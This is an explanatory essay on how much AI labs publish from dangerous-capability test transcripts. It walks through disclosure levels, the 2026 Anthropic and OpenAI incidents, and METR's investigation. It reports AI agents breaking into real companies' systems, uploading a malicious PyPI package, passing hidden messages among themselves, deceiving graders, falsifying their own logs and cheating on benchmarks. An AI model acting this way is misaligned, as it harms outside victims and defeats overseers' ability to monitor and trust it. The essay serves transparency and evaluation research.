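# How much transcript detail AI labs should publish about dangerous capability tests

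## What a test transcript is and how much of it can be made public

Companies that build large AI models run dangerous capability tests before and after release. These tests check whether a model can, for example, break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon. The largest developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, report the results in a system card, a document that they publish with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. The results are based on transcripts, which record the instructions the model received, its reasoning, the actions it took and their outcomes.

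Outsiders see little of most test transcripts. A lab can publish only a score, quote a few lines, or put a whole transcript online. Readers need enough detail to check the lab's conclusions, but if the lab publishes too much, some of them may learn how to carry out the attack that the model performed in the test.

### A capture-the-flag exercise

Many cybersecurity tests are modeled on the capture-the-flag contests in which human hackers train and compete. Anthropic described the set-up in a September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its models got into real companies' systems during such tests. The model receives a fictional scenario and a target machine, and must retrieve a secret piece of information, the flag, from that machine. The flag is usually too long to guess, so a model that submits the right one has almost certainly reached the place where the testers put it. The model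 works as an agent, meaning it pursues the task by itself with tools such as a command line or a browser. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task.

Testers often switch off the model's safeguards for these runs, which Anthropic calls standard practice for cybersecurity evaluations. A released model has usually been trained to refuse certain requests, and separate programs called classifiers detect dangerous topics and intervene. Both safeguards interfere with measurement, because a model that refuses to attack the practice machine fails the test even if it knows how. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a government study of agents on hacking tasks, reports that one agent refused in 10% of its attempts and another triggered its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%.

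How a lab scores refusals can determine whether a model crosses a warning line. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a biology test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on know-how behind biological threats. The model scored 63% on its answers as given and 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. OpenAI's warning line for this test, taken from expert consensus, is 80%. Labs can also test a "helpful-only" version of the model, from which they have removed most of the tendency to refuse. But Anthropic noticed that the helpful-only version of its Claude Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks.

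Switching off the safeguards also makes the transcript more sensitive, because it can then contain help that an ordinary user of the released product would not get.

### The parts of a transcript

According to the AI Security Institute, a transcript typically includes the initial task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls, and the tools' outputs. Other sources call this record a log, trace or trajectory. An invented, harmless example shows how the parts fit together.

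Suppose a lab builds a practice machine for a made-up bakery and hides a phrase on it. The transcript opens with the system prompt, the standing instructions the tester writes before the run. Here the tester tells the model that this is an exercise, that it should find and submit a secret phrase hidden on the bakery's machine, and that it has no internet access. The chain of thought follows, which is the text in which the model reasons before it acts: "I don't know what is on this machine, so I'll list the files first." The model then makes a tool call, in this case a command to list the files. The tool output is the machine's reply, here three files named recipes, staff rota and old notes. The model writes that the recipes look promising, opens them, and finds a method for rye bread. It opens the old notes next, finds the phrase, and submits it. A grading program compares the submission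 with the right answer and gives the run a score of 1.

The lab had meant to put the phrase behind a locked account, but an engineer left a copy in the notes by mistake. The score of 1 is accurate, but the model never had to get into the account. OpenAI had a similar problem with a protein-binding test. Its staff read the transcripts and found that some versions of the model had used a label left in the test environment to infer how many correct answers to expect. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to retire the test.

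Real transcripts have the same parts, but the loop of reasoning, tool call and output repeats for hours without a human stepping in. The reasoning is sometimes summarised or incomplete, so two transcripts of the same run may be rather different. Outsiders often get a summary instead of the "raw" chain of thought, which is the version nobody has summarised or reworded. When the AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra through the ordinary customer interface, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

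### Seven levels of disclosure

A lab that has finished the bakery test could publish any of the following, from least to most.

1. Score only: one success in one attempt. Readers can compare the model with other models and with its predecessors.
2. A written summary: the model found the phrase in a leftover file after one dead end. Readers get an explanation of the score, in the lab's words and on the lab's authority.
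3. Selected excerpts: the lines in which the model decides to open the old notes. Readers get the model's exact wording at the moments that the lab picked.
4. Paraphrased excerpts: the lab rewords passages that it would rather not print, such as the commands. Readers can follow more of the steps, at the cost of the wording.
5. One redacted transcript: the whole run from system prompt to score, minus the details that the lab has masked. Readers see the order of events and the dead ends, and can judge whether the excerpts were fair to that run.
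6. A random sample of transcripts: chance picks the runs, and the lab does not. Readers can estimate how often a behaviour occurs.
7. All transcripts with the test environment: the practice machine comes too. Readers who have access to the model can run the test again and see whether they get the same result.

This order is rough, because a transcript with most of its text blacked out may be less informative than a candid summary, and a paraphrase can be safer to print than a quotation while covering more of the run. Labs also mix levels within one publication. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra consists mostly of scores and summaries, but six days after release OpenAI added examples from the model's chain of thought to illustrate one alignment finding. Anthropic went further with its 2026 incidents and released the transcript of one run.

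The seventh level has a drawback unrelated to attackers. Once a test is public, it may end up in later models' training data, and their scores then reflect memory as well as skill. OpenAI suspects a version of this on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. In one task, GPT-6 Astra could not build a working attack from the flaw it was given. It then recalled a different flaw, already public, and used that to break in. Labs like to keep some tests unpublished for this reason, and OpenAI points out that its 60 know-how questions have never been published.

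### How much there is to publish

The AI Security Institute's study covered 71 capture-the-flag tasks and agents built on nine models, producing 6,390 transcripts, or ten per model per task. Many were as long as a novel. The seven runs behind Anthropic's 2026 incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Those are single projects, whereas Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts to find out whether it had missed any incidents. Most of these may not have come from dangerous capability tests, since the search also covered training environments, the logs of subordinate agents and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. An automated pass first flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude, Anthropic's own model, then reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each transcript would need about 4,000 years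 of full-time work to review all 481 million, and more than 75 years to review the flagged ones alone.

So labs can rarely publish everything, and checking the transcripts is a bigger obstacle than storing them. Before a lab releases a transcript, someone has to look for working attack methods, the names of affected companies, passwords and personal data. A model can do much of this, but Anthropic's experience is a reason for some caution. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, relied on an AI agent to gather the relevant runs and missed a set that also had internet access, which included one of the four incidents.

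A lab could check and release every transcript from a single test of modest size. OpenAI, for example, scores ExploitBench over five attempts at each of the 41 flaws, or 205 runs for one model at one setting. Asking for "all transcripts" therefore makes much more sense for a specific test than for a whole company.

### What system cards contain in late 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared labs' reports by what the tests covered, what the lab disclosed about its methods, and how the lab classified the model under its own safety framework. Those categories still describe the reports fairly well a year later, although the reports are longer.

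On cybersecurity, a typical entry names a set of tasks, explains what counts as success, and gives the new model's score beside an older one's. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 10 of 22 capture-the-flag challenges modelled on the kinds of software in OpenAI's internal systems, while its predecessor solved one. For longer exercises, the entry describes what happened. In one, OpenAI's experts had the model attack a widely used browser, with up to 64 subordinate agents and no hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had one that worked on the official release. OpenAI's account of this exercise is two short paragraphs long and is followed by results from an outside tester, the security firm Irregular.

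Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has a similar cyber chapter, with four named sets of tests, including ExploitBench, and a section on outside testing by the AI Security Institute. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is offered without them to vetted users. Anthropic notes which version it used in each test. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) spends about seven pages on cybersecurity and twelve on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Both of Google's chapters cover threat models, an assessment against the company's capability thresholds, and independent outside testing.

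The biology entries rely more on human judgement. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had experts work through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Of three chemistry experts, two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it a 0. Anthropic describes the types of mistakes the model made, such as scaling errors of a factor of ten and dose figures that proved to be guesses, but doesn't reproduce the exchanges where they occurred. This is a good written summary, and for biology it may be about as much detail as a public document can safely give, but readers can't tell from it why one chemist disagreed so sharply with the other two.

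Even the scores need context to be compared. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems on which human virologists averaged 22.1%. Anthropic reports 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI reports 56% for GPT-6 Astra, or 63% with refusals counted as correct. SecureBio, the nonprofit that helped create the test, measured 58% on an earlier version of Astra after leaving out the questions the model refused. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from a helpful-only version of its model. The two labs also use different thresholds. Anthropic treats the experts' average as notable, while OpenAI uses 31%, roughly the level that the top fifth of experts reach. The two models may be about equal, but a reader can't tell from the headline scores alone.

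The format of these cards has become stable. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's November card and found the biology and cyber sections numbered the same as in June. He said he had reviewed so many cards that he now concentrates on what is new.

Labs are fairly open about the kinds of detail they leave out. OpenAI withholds the names and detailed configurations of the products that GPT-6 Astra broke into, and how the attacks worked, because the makers may not have fixed the flaws yet. It also withholds three detailed biological attack scenarios as information hazards, meaning true information that could do harm if it spread, though it showed them to selected outside experts. Anthropic publishes a separate risk report, with redactions, that argues for an overall view of the danger from all its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August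 has a section on what those redactions may cover.

These omissions already depend on the reader and the date. The outside experts saw scenarios that the public did not, and there is less reason to hide a browser flaw once the browser's maker has fixed it and users have installed the fix. A lab could publish the full bakery transcript today. For the 41 hours of work on the browser, or a biologist's long session with a helpful-only model, a lab has to decide how much to disclose, to whom, and when.

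## What Anthropic and OpenAI published after their 2026 test incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic published a summary on July 30 and, six weeks later, one redacted test transcript. OpenAI wrote a 37-page report and allowed two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to print thirty short excerpts of its models' reasoning in their own report.

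### Anthropic's summary of July 30

Anthropic began searching its own test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and disclosed what it found a week later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that all three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises that involved the outside tester Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

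In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Real systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them, a security company's scanner, to get further into that company. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

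Anthropic's post is a written summary with a few quoted words. It names Irregular, PyPI and two of the three models, but not the three organisations or the package, and it gives no date for the upload. *Incident 1628*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, notes the missing date and says only that the earliest of the incidents went back to April. Anthropic's post does say that the package was online for "roughly one hour" and ran on 15 real systems.

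Anthropic also promised to release a "lightly redacted" transcript of the PyPI run within a week. It held back the transcripts of the other five runs to protect the affected organisations, and said it would work to release them once it could.

That reason is plausible, given the rest of the post. Four of the five runs hit the company that shared its name with the fictional target, so those transcripts would probably identify the victim from the opening instructions onwards. The transcript of the third incident may contain thousands of real addresses. Anthropic had also not yet managed to reach one of the three organisations, and strangers could have used a transcript to get into a company that did not know about the first break-in.

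The PyPI run was easier to release because the registry had already removed the package and the model had not set out to attack the security company, which it did not know existed. Anthropic can't fairly be accused of picking a flattering example, since it later judged this run the most worrying of all.

### How outsiders found the package

Anthropic described the security company fairly specifically, as having a scanner that routinely installed Python packages and checked them for malware. Few companies do this, and at least one wanted to be ruled out. On July 31, Sharma (2026) announced in *Anthropic Incident* that the security company StepSecurity was not the victim and that Anthropic had confirmed this in writing. Such a denial helps the company that makes it but also shortens the list of candidates. If every firm with such a scanner except the victim had received the same confirmation,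 readers could have identified the victim by elimination.

Corgea (2026), another security company, wrongly linked Anthropic's disclosure to a package called anthropickit and listed the kinds of machines that might be affected. A team that relied on this advisory would have searched its machines for the wrong name and might have concluded that they were safe.

On September 6, an amateur who goes by Boyd posted a document that correctly identified the package as mlflow-ui, a name that imitates the widely used tool mlflow. Boyd posted it in Swarmchasers, an online chat group for people who look for traces of AI agents on the open web. Boyd thought the document was about a month old, which would mean the package's name had stayed secret for little more than a week.

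Hakan (2026) explains in *Edition 14*, a reporter's newsletter, that this was easy to check. On July 18, public databases of PyPI downloads recorded 19 downloads of mlflow-ui with the standard installation tool, against 778,243 of the real mlflow. The registry's public change log shows that a user created mlflow-ui that day and that it was in quarantine within 18 minutes of publication. The 19 downloads and 18 minutes don't exactly match Anthropic's figures of 15 systems and an hour, so the records made Boyd's answer likely but could not confirm it.

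Hakan adds that the method works only if the searcher already has some idea of what to look for. Anthropic's July post gave readers much of that idea by disclosing that the package was on PyPI, that its name had not existed there before, that it disappeared after about an hour, and that very few machines ran it. Many packages fit each of these facts, but probably only a handful fit all four. Boyd said the search was done "with the help of A.I.", so it may not have taken much patience.

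Withholding the package's name gave less protection because the package was already publicly documented. OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), a record in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, dates from the morning of July 18, about 15 minutes after the package was created. By July 28 the database had received reports on it from two separate sources. The record omitted only the package's connection to Anthropic, so an attacker could read about how the package worked before Anthropic had disclosed anything.

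Ordinary readers could see from the two numbers in the summary that the damage was limited. Anthropic could have conveyed nearly as much with "fewer than 50 systems" and "a few hours at most", which would have made the search harder. It could also have named the package. Since PyPI had removed it and scanners had flagged it, this would probably have done less harm than the guessing did. The same reasoning doesn't apply to naming the victim, because the public records identify the package but not the security company whose scanner leaked its login details.

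### The transcript of September 9

Anthropic had promised the transcript within a week, but had not published it when that week ended on August 6. On August 31, the company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that an in-depth analysis was still under way. It published the transcript with that analysis on September 9, almost five weeks late, and said it did so to let others build on its work.

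Anthropic appears to have wanted to finish its own analysis before outsiders read the transcript. The delay helped readers somewhat, because the assessment includes a timeline of the run's 1,881 actions and gives action numbers for its quotations, so readers can check what came before and after each one. But Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents in the meantime. If it had published the transcript in the first week of August, outsiders could have tested the original explanation while it was still the company's official account.

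Anthropic's light redaction evidently left a good deal of code in the 1,022-page PDF, since Hakan recommends reading it but skipping the parts in which the model writes code. The package's name also seems to have become public that day, as OSV received an updated report late in the evening of September 9 that attributes mlflow-ui to Anthropic's agent. The victim stayed anonymous. Anthropic's account of the run calls it only "a real security vendor", in keeping with the reason the company gave in July for withholding material.

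Anthropic first wrote in its assessment that PyPI had removed the package after about 90 minutes, then corrected this the next day to less than an hour. Anyone who knew the package's name could already have caught the mistake by checking PyPI's public log.

Few people can read a thousand pages in a day, so the first coverage followed Anthropic's interpretation. On September 10, the security company Socket published Gooding (2026), *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude's PyPI Attack*. The title is Anthropic's diagnosis almost word for word. A lab that publishes its own analysis with a transcript has a large influence on how people first understand the transcript.

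Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in the same assessment, which brought the total to seven runs, of which readers could examine one. Anthropic's stated reason for caution, the safety of the victims, applies most clearly to the Opus 4.7 runs, in which the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The case for caution in the other runs is harder for outsiders to judge, because they would have to read a transcript to tell whether it could be made safe to publish.

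A separate incident followed a similar course. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests, in which testers had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic left this incident out of its September assessment and planned to analyse the transcripts later. On October 23, *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) covered a new disclosure about the incident. Three days later, more than eleven weeks after the institute's report, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quoted what the model had written to a volunteer who had objected: "I don't think your warning is fair."

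### What OpenAI put in its report

OpenAI's incident was larger. In early July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to leave each other messages in a shared storage system. Some reached the internet, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

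Hugging Face's chief executive asked for the agents' transcripts, and Congress requested logs. In the technical report it published on August 26, OpenAI describes the break-in day by day and states that the agents ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI identifies some of the flaws by their public catalogue numbers and explains how the agents combined them. One company whose service the agents used appears only as "Organization 1".

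This account includes almost none of the models' reasoning, although OpenAI relied on it heavily. As part of a review of millions of runs, its staff searched the chain of thought from past training and test runs and reported the results as statistics and charts. Some of these are informative. For example, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved, which supports OpenAI's view that impossible tasks drove the agents to look for a way out. Others are vague, such as a chart whose caption describes its coverage only as "some part of training".

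OpenAI also writes that the models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated graders, but it quotes none of that reasoning. The only agent message it quotes is a short note asking others to upload a missing file. It also includes a message in which an agent trades test answers, but labels it as hypothetical.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report omitted the prompt it had given the agents, any code snippets, and the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had already shown at the Black Hat security conference on August 5. OpenAI did not respond when *Fortune* asked about the missing prompt. Forlini found the report notably less technical than the one Hugging Face had published on July 29, which was a few pages shorter but included lines of code and evidence from the company's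 systems.

Fear of misuse doesn't explain why OpenAI left out the agents' reasoning. A lab trying to keep dangerous knowledge from attackers would obscure the steps of the break-in, and could safely publish most of the agents' deliberations about whether to join it. OpenAI did roughly the reverse. There are some good reasons for its openness about the steps. Hugging Face had already described the attack from its side, and OpenAI had reported the storage system's flaws to its maker, JFrog, and helped test the repairs.

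### Thirty excerpts

On the same day, METR and Redwood Research published their own account, 91 pages long. Two METR employees and one from Redwood had spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best public source on the agents' reasoning.

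METR's public report would have been even better if OpenAI had not limited it to thirty raw excerpts from the chain of thought, for intellectual property reasons. The private version METR gave to OpenAI contained more than 100. METR paraphrased others in curly braces, so readers can always tell the paraphrases from the agents' actual words.

When one agent came across the shared messages, its raw reasoning began "OH MY GOD!" Another agent's reaction to a successful experiment appears only as a paraphrase, which opens with "[Excitement]". The reader learns that the agent was excited, or at least wrote as if it was, but not what it wrote. That's enough for many purposes, but the wording matters more when the question is whether an agent knew it was doing something wrong. For that question, METR could use one of its thirty quotations, from an agent that had just noted that the attack was outside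 its task: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Paraphrasing also requires understanding the original, and the agents' notes are often cryptic. METR marks doubtful words with angle brackets inside the braces. In one case it was so unsure of an agent's meaning that it printed no paraphrase, to avoid a false impression of precision, and the excerpt was not among the thirty it had chosen to quote. A verbatim quotation would have let readers try to interpret the excerpt themselves. The limit on quotations therefore removed some of the evidence that was hardest to interpret, for which a second opinion would have been most useful.

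The limit applied to reasoning but not to the messages between agents, which METR quotes at length. OpenAI's other redactions were also about how its models work. It removed some figures on the size of the transcripts, some context on how the main model was trained and used, and METR's method for estimating how much activity was lost when the agents' computers were reset. It also masked half of an agent's name, which appears as "PHASEONE[big]". The missing part may have been a number for the agent's budget, since METR prints another message with "[small budget]" in place of a figure.

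### How METR described the cuts

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, except a general description of the scope and terms of the work. A company with that right can perhaps also remove any mention of the deletions, so readers may not know that anything is missing.

METR and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction, and the report marks many of them in the text or in footnotes. To cover the rest, METR put a "redaction summary statement" on the first page, in which it declares that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR could not honestly have printed this if OpenAI had deleted something important and the two had failed to agree on how to describe it.

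This is a clever method that other investigators could easily copy. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what is important, but METR has seen both versions and has a reputation to lose. A more serious limitation is that the statement covers only deletions. METR also made corrections and changed the drafts' structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Some of these edits probably improved the report, but others may have softened it, and readers cannot tell which ones did.

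The statement also does not cover questions that METR did not get to ask. OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13 and agreed to seven questions, on matters such as the models involved, their instructions, their reasoning and their attempts at concealment. METR did not examine the first message boards, which agents had built during training in May, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether OpenAI had investigated it properly. Even questions within the scope could get answers with little detail. For example, METR was allowed to report on the prompt, but it describes the instructions in a few sentences and does not print them.

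A difference between the two reports shows why the scope matters. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it received, in which agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions, mostly in small and obvious tests. The two statements may refer to different logs or different runs. But METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreement did not cover checking that report's claims, so readers have to reconcile the two reports themselves.

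### Why METR accepted the terms

METR says in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it did not want to discourage them from calling in outside researchers after a serious incident. It says this affected its judgement calls while it was drafting the report and negotiating the redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

There is a good case for the bargain. OpenAI had invited the investigators voluntarily, and without them the public would have had only the company's version. Access also improved over time. METR started with about 80 transcripts selected by OpenAI, then received some 200 more. OpenAI estimated that these 285 or so captured only about 30% of the agents' relevant activity. METR offered to publish on the basis of these transcripts, with a clear warning. OpenAI at first preferred this because it would be faster, but in mid-August it invited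 the team back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR discovered only then that agents had falsified parts of their records. An investigator who had insisted on unlimited publication rights in July might never have had the access needed to discover this.

METR admits that an investigator who hopes to be invited back has a motive to be gentle. The footnote at least lets readers allow for that. Most of METR's other dependencies are disclosed too. It took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR is not confident it would have noticed if those agents had misled it.

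These weaknesses would be less worrying if a second team could use the same transcripts to check whether METR's excerpts were typical and its tone was fair. The terms ruled that out for the general public, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's candour about its own position instead of on published transcripts.

### Why raw reasoning is a trade secret

OpenAI cited intellectual property as the reason for most of the cuts and did not elaborate. The most familiar commercial worry is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. A rival's model can learn what to produce from final answers, but a chain of thought also shows it which approach to try first, how to notice a mistake, and when to give up on a plan. Developers spend a great deal of money training models to be persistent, and a long transcript gives a rival a worked example of that persistence.

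According to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*, Anthropic's public model Fable 5 passes questions about distillation, like risky questions about hacking, chemistry and biology, to a weaker model.

This is a strong argument against publishing all of OpenAI's transcripts. METR reports that many of them ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write. If 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens each, they would contain 2.6 billion tokens of a frontier model working on difficult problems, although much of that would be output from tools.

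The risk that competitors would train on the excerpts is a weak argument against printing 100 instead of 30, because no one could train a competitive model on 70 more snippets of a sentence or two. OpenAI may instead have worried about giving away clues to its training methods. The excerpts are written in a clipped private shorthand, from which a specialist might infer something about how the model learned to reason. But 30 excerpts show that style about as well as 100 do. Unless the other 70 contained particular secrets, which METR could have masked one by one, a fixed number looks more like a negotiating position than an assessment of risk.

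Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview is a different kind of document, but it has a more careful rule for redactions. Anthropic may redact text only if it would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree that the public benefit doesn't justify. Some outside reviewers see the redacted text, and Anthropic asks them to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Under the second ground, the company still decides how to weigh its own interests against the public's, but it must consider both. OpenAI's agreement with METR let OpenAI remove anything that was not already public, whatever its value to readers.

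### The two labs compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Summary (July 30); assessment and one redacted transcript of 1,022 pages (September 9) | Its own 37-page report and METR's 91-page report with thirty raw excerpts of reasoning (both August 26) |
| Withheld | The other six transcripts; the victims' names | The transcripts; the prompt; most of the reasoning; details of training; the name of "Organization 1" |
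| Main reason given | Protecting the affected organisations | Intellectual property |
| Who checked | METR, under an agreement for an initial eight weeks; anyone, for the published run | METR and Redwood Research, in six days on site with about 1,300 transcripts |

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in September, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. OpenAI gave its investigators less time and a narrower scope, but they finished before Anthropic's investigators had properly started.

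A single transcript from OpenAI would have been less useful than the one Anthropic released. In Anthropic's PyPI run, one model worked alone, so one transcript records the whole incident. OpenAI's agents acted on messages from hundreds of others, and METR needed a nearly complete set of transcripts to reliably trace which agent had written what. Publishing even one would also have required removing many stolen passwords and keys. Still, a heavily redacted transcript would have shown the prompt that *Fortune* asked about and one agent's full reasoning for deciding to join the attack. It would have been only a few million tokens long, which is too little to be of much use to a competitor.

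## What outsiders can check with a transcript and not with a summary

A summary gives readers the lab's findings. With a transcript, they can look for things the lab missed and check whether the lab misjudged what it saw. They need access to the model itself to confirm that it would do the same thing again. People call all of this "reproducing" a result, but the checks require different materials.

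### Re-reading, rerunning and retesting

Outsiders need only the transcript to review a run, as long as it includes the instructions, the correct answer and the grader's decision. Anyone who read the invented bakery transcript would see that the secret phrase was in the old notes and discount the score of 1.

Software researchers already use published transcripts to check test results. SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real faults in public software, hosts transcripts for the entries on its leaderboard. After users discovered that agents could look up the official fix in a project's stored history, they went back through the old transcripts to see how much this had distorted the rankings. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, guidance from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the case. CAISI also learned from other testers'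 transcripts that those testers ran SWE-bench without internet access, while its own agents had been online. The test's documentation had not made the preferred set-up clear.

To rerun a test, outsiders need the exact version of the model, the test environment, the prompts, the tools, and any limits on time or text. They also need to know how many attempts the model had and how the lab combined them. Evaluators sometimes count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and sometimes only if every attempt does. A model that succeeds on half of its attempts at each task will score about 99.9% under the first rule with ten attempts, but about 3% under the second with five.

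Access to the model is the hardest of these to get. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that some providers replace the model behind a given name without notice. For dangerous capability tests, outsiders may also need a version without safeguards, which few labs would give to strangers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks thorough investigators must be able to run every model involved in an incident and have complete transcripts or environments. With both a model and a transcript, researchers can restart the model from a chosen point in a run, as Anthropic did when it studied its 2026 incidents.

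Retesting means checking the lab's conclusion with a different test. It requires access to the model and a clear statement of what the lab concluded, but not the original transcripts. In OpenAI's 2025 report on its model o3, o3 scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which each question has one right answer, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later tested both models on the harder version, which requires selecting every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) suggest in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. Rereading the original transcripts might not have revealed this, because every run could have worked properly.

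### What evaluators have found in transcripts

In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they take people. The estimate depended on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gave 11.3 hours (METR, 2026). Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

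Readers learn all this from a candid summary, but they have to accept METR's decisions about which runs count as cheating. Some decisions are easy, such as when the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Others may be harder, and because the test has few very long tasks, reclassifying a handful of runs could change the estimate considerably.

Models also cheat on hacking tests. Hamin and Edelman, who work at CAISI, searched the agency's past transcripts with an AI tool and had people confirm the successful cases of cheating. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs, usually by finding a published solution online. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, which asks models to exploit known software flaws, the figure was at least 4.8%. In one of CAISI's examples, GPT-4o had to use a particular flaw to make a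 server hang. Instead, it flooded the server with data until the server stopped responding, and the automatic grader gave it full marks.

Attempts to cheat are more common than successes. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it checked had tried to cheat on hacking tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says that staff read transcripts before the institute publishes any capability score and that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated one. Outsiders can't check this without the transcripts.

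Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. In a dangerous capability test, underestimating the model is usually worse, because a lab might then release it with too few safeguards. Transcripts have exposed several causes of scores that are too low.

Outsiders can use transcripts to check whether a test is broken. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined runs by 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent deals with a simulated airline customer. They scored each model by how likely it was to succeed at a task five times out of five. They first looked at tasks that nearly every agent failed, especially those where the more capable agents did relatively badly. AI models then judged whether each answer deserved to pass, without seeing the grader's verdict, and the researchers checked the tasks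 by hand.

Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline policy that the agent had to follow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing all 25 raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Those averages imply that agents scored under 2% on the flawed tasks, so half of the test measured almost nothing. The average was bound to rise somewhat, because the researchers began with tasks that agents failed and were less likely to notice flaws that made a task too easy. But they identified a specific error in each of the 25 tasks, and another team had independently found many of the same problems. τ-Bench tests customer service, and the proportion of flawed tasks may be quite different in hacking tests. Still, it was a well-known test, and anyone who trusted its scores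 would have underrated the agents by half.

Refusals also lower scores. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the AI Security Institute's detailed account of its study of 6,390 runs, describes an anonymous model, B4, that never engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. B4 sent most of its apologies through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The grader counted these runs as failures, although the institute couldn't say whether B4 was able to solve the tasks. The institute's shorter account leaves B4 out, which suggests that a summary can omit an important result even when its writers have no reason to hide it.

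The same study found signs that better prompts might have raised some scores. AISI had instructed the models to use a tool at every step, but three of them did so in fewer than 75% of their messages. Two others barely used their reasoning allowance, although AISI had set it to high. A reader who saw only the scores would probably blame the models for failures that a different set-up might have prevented.

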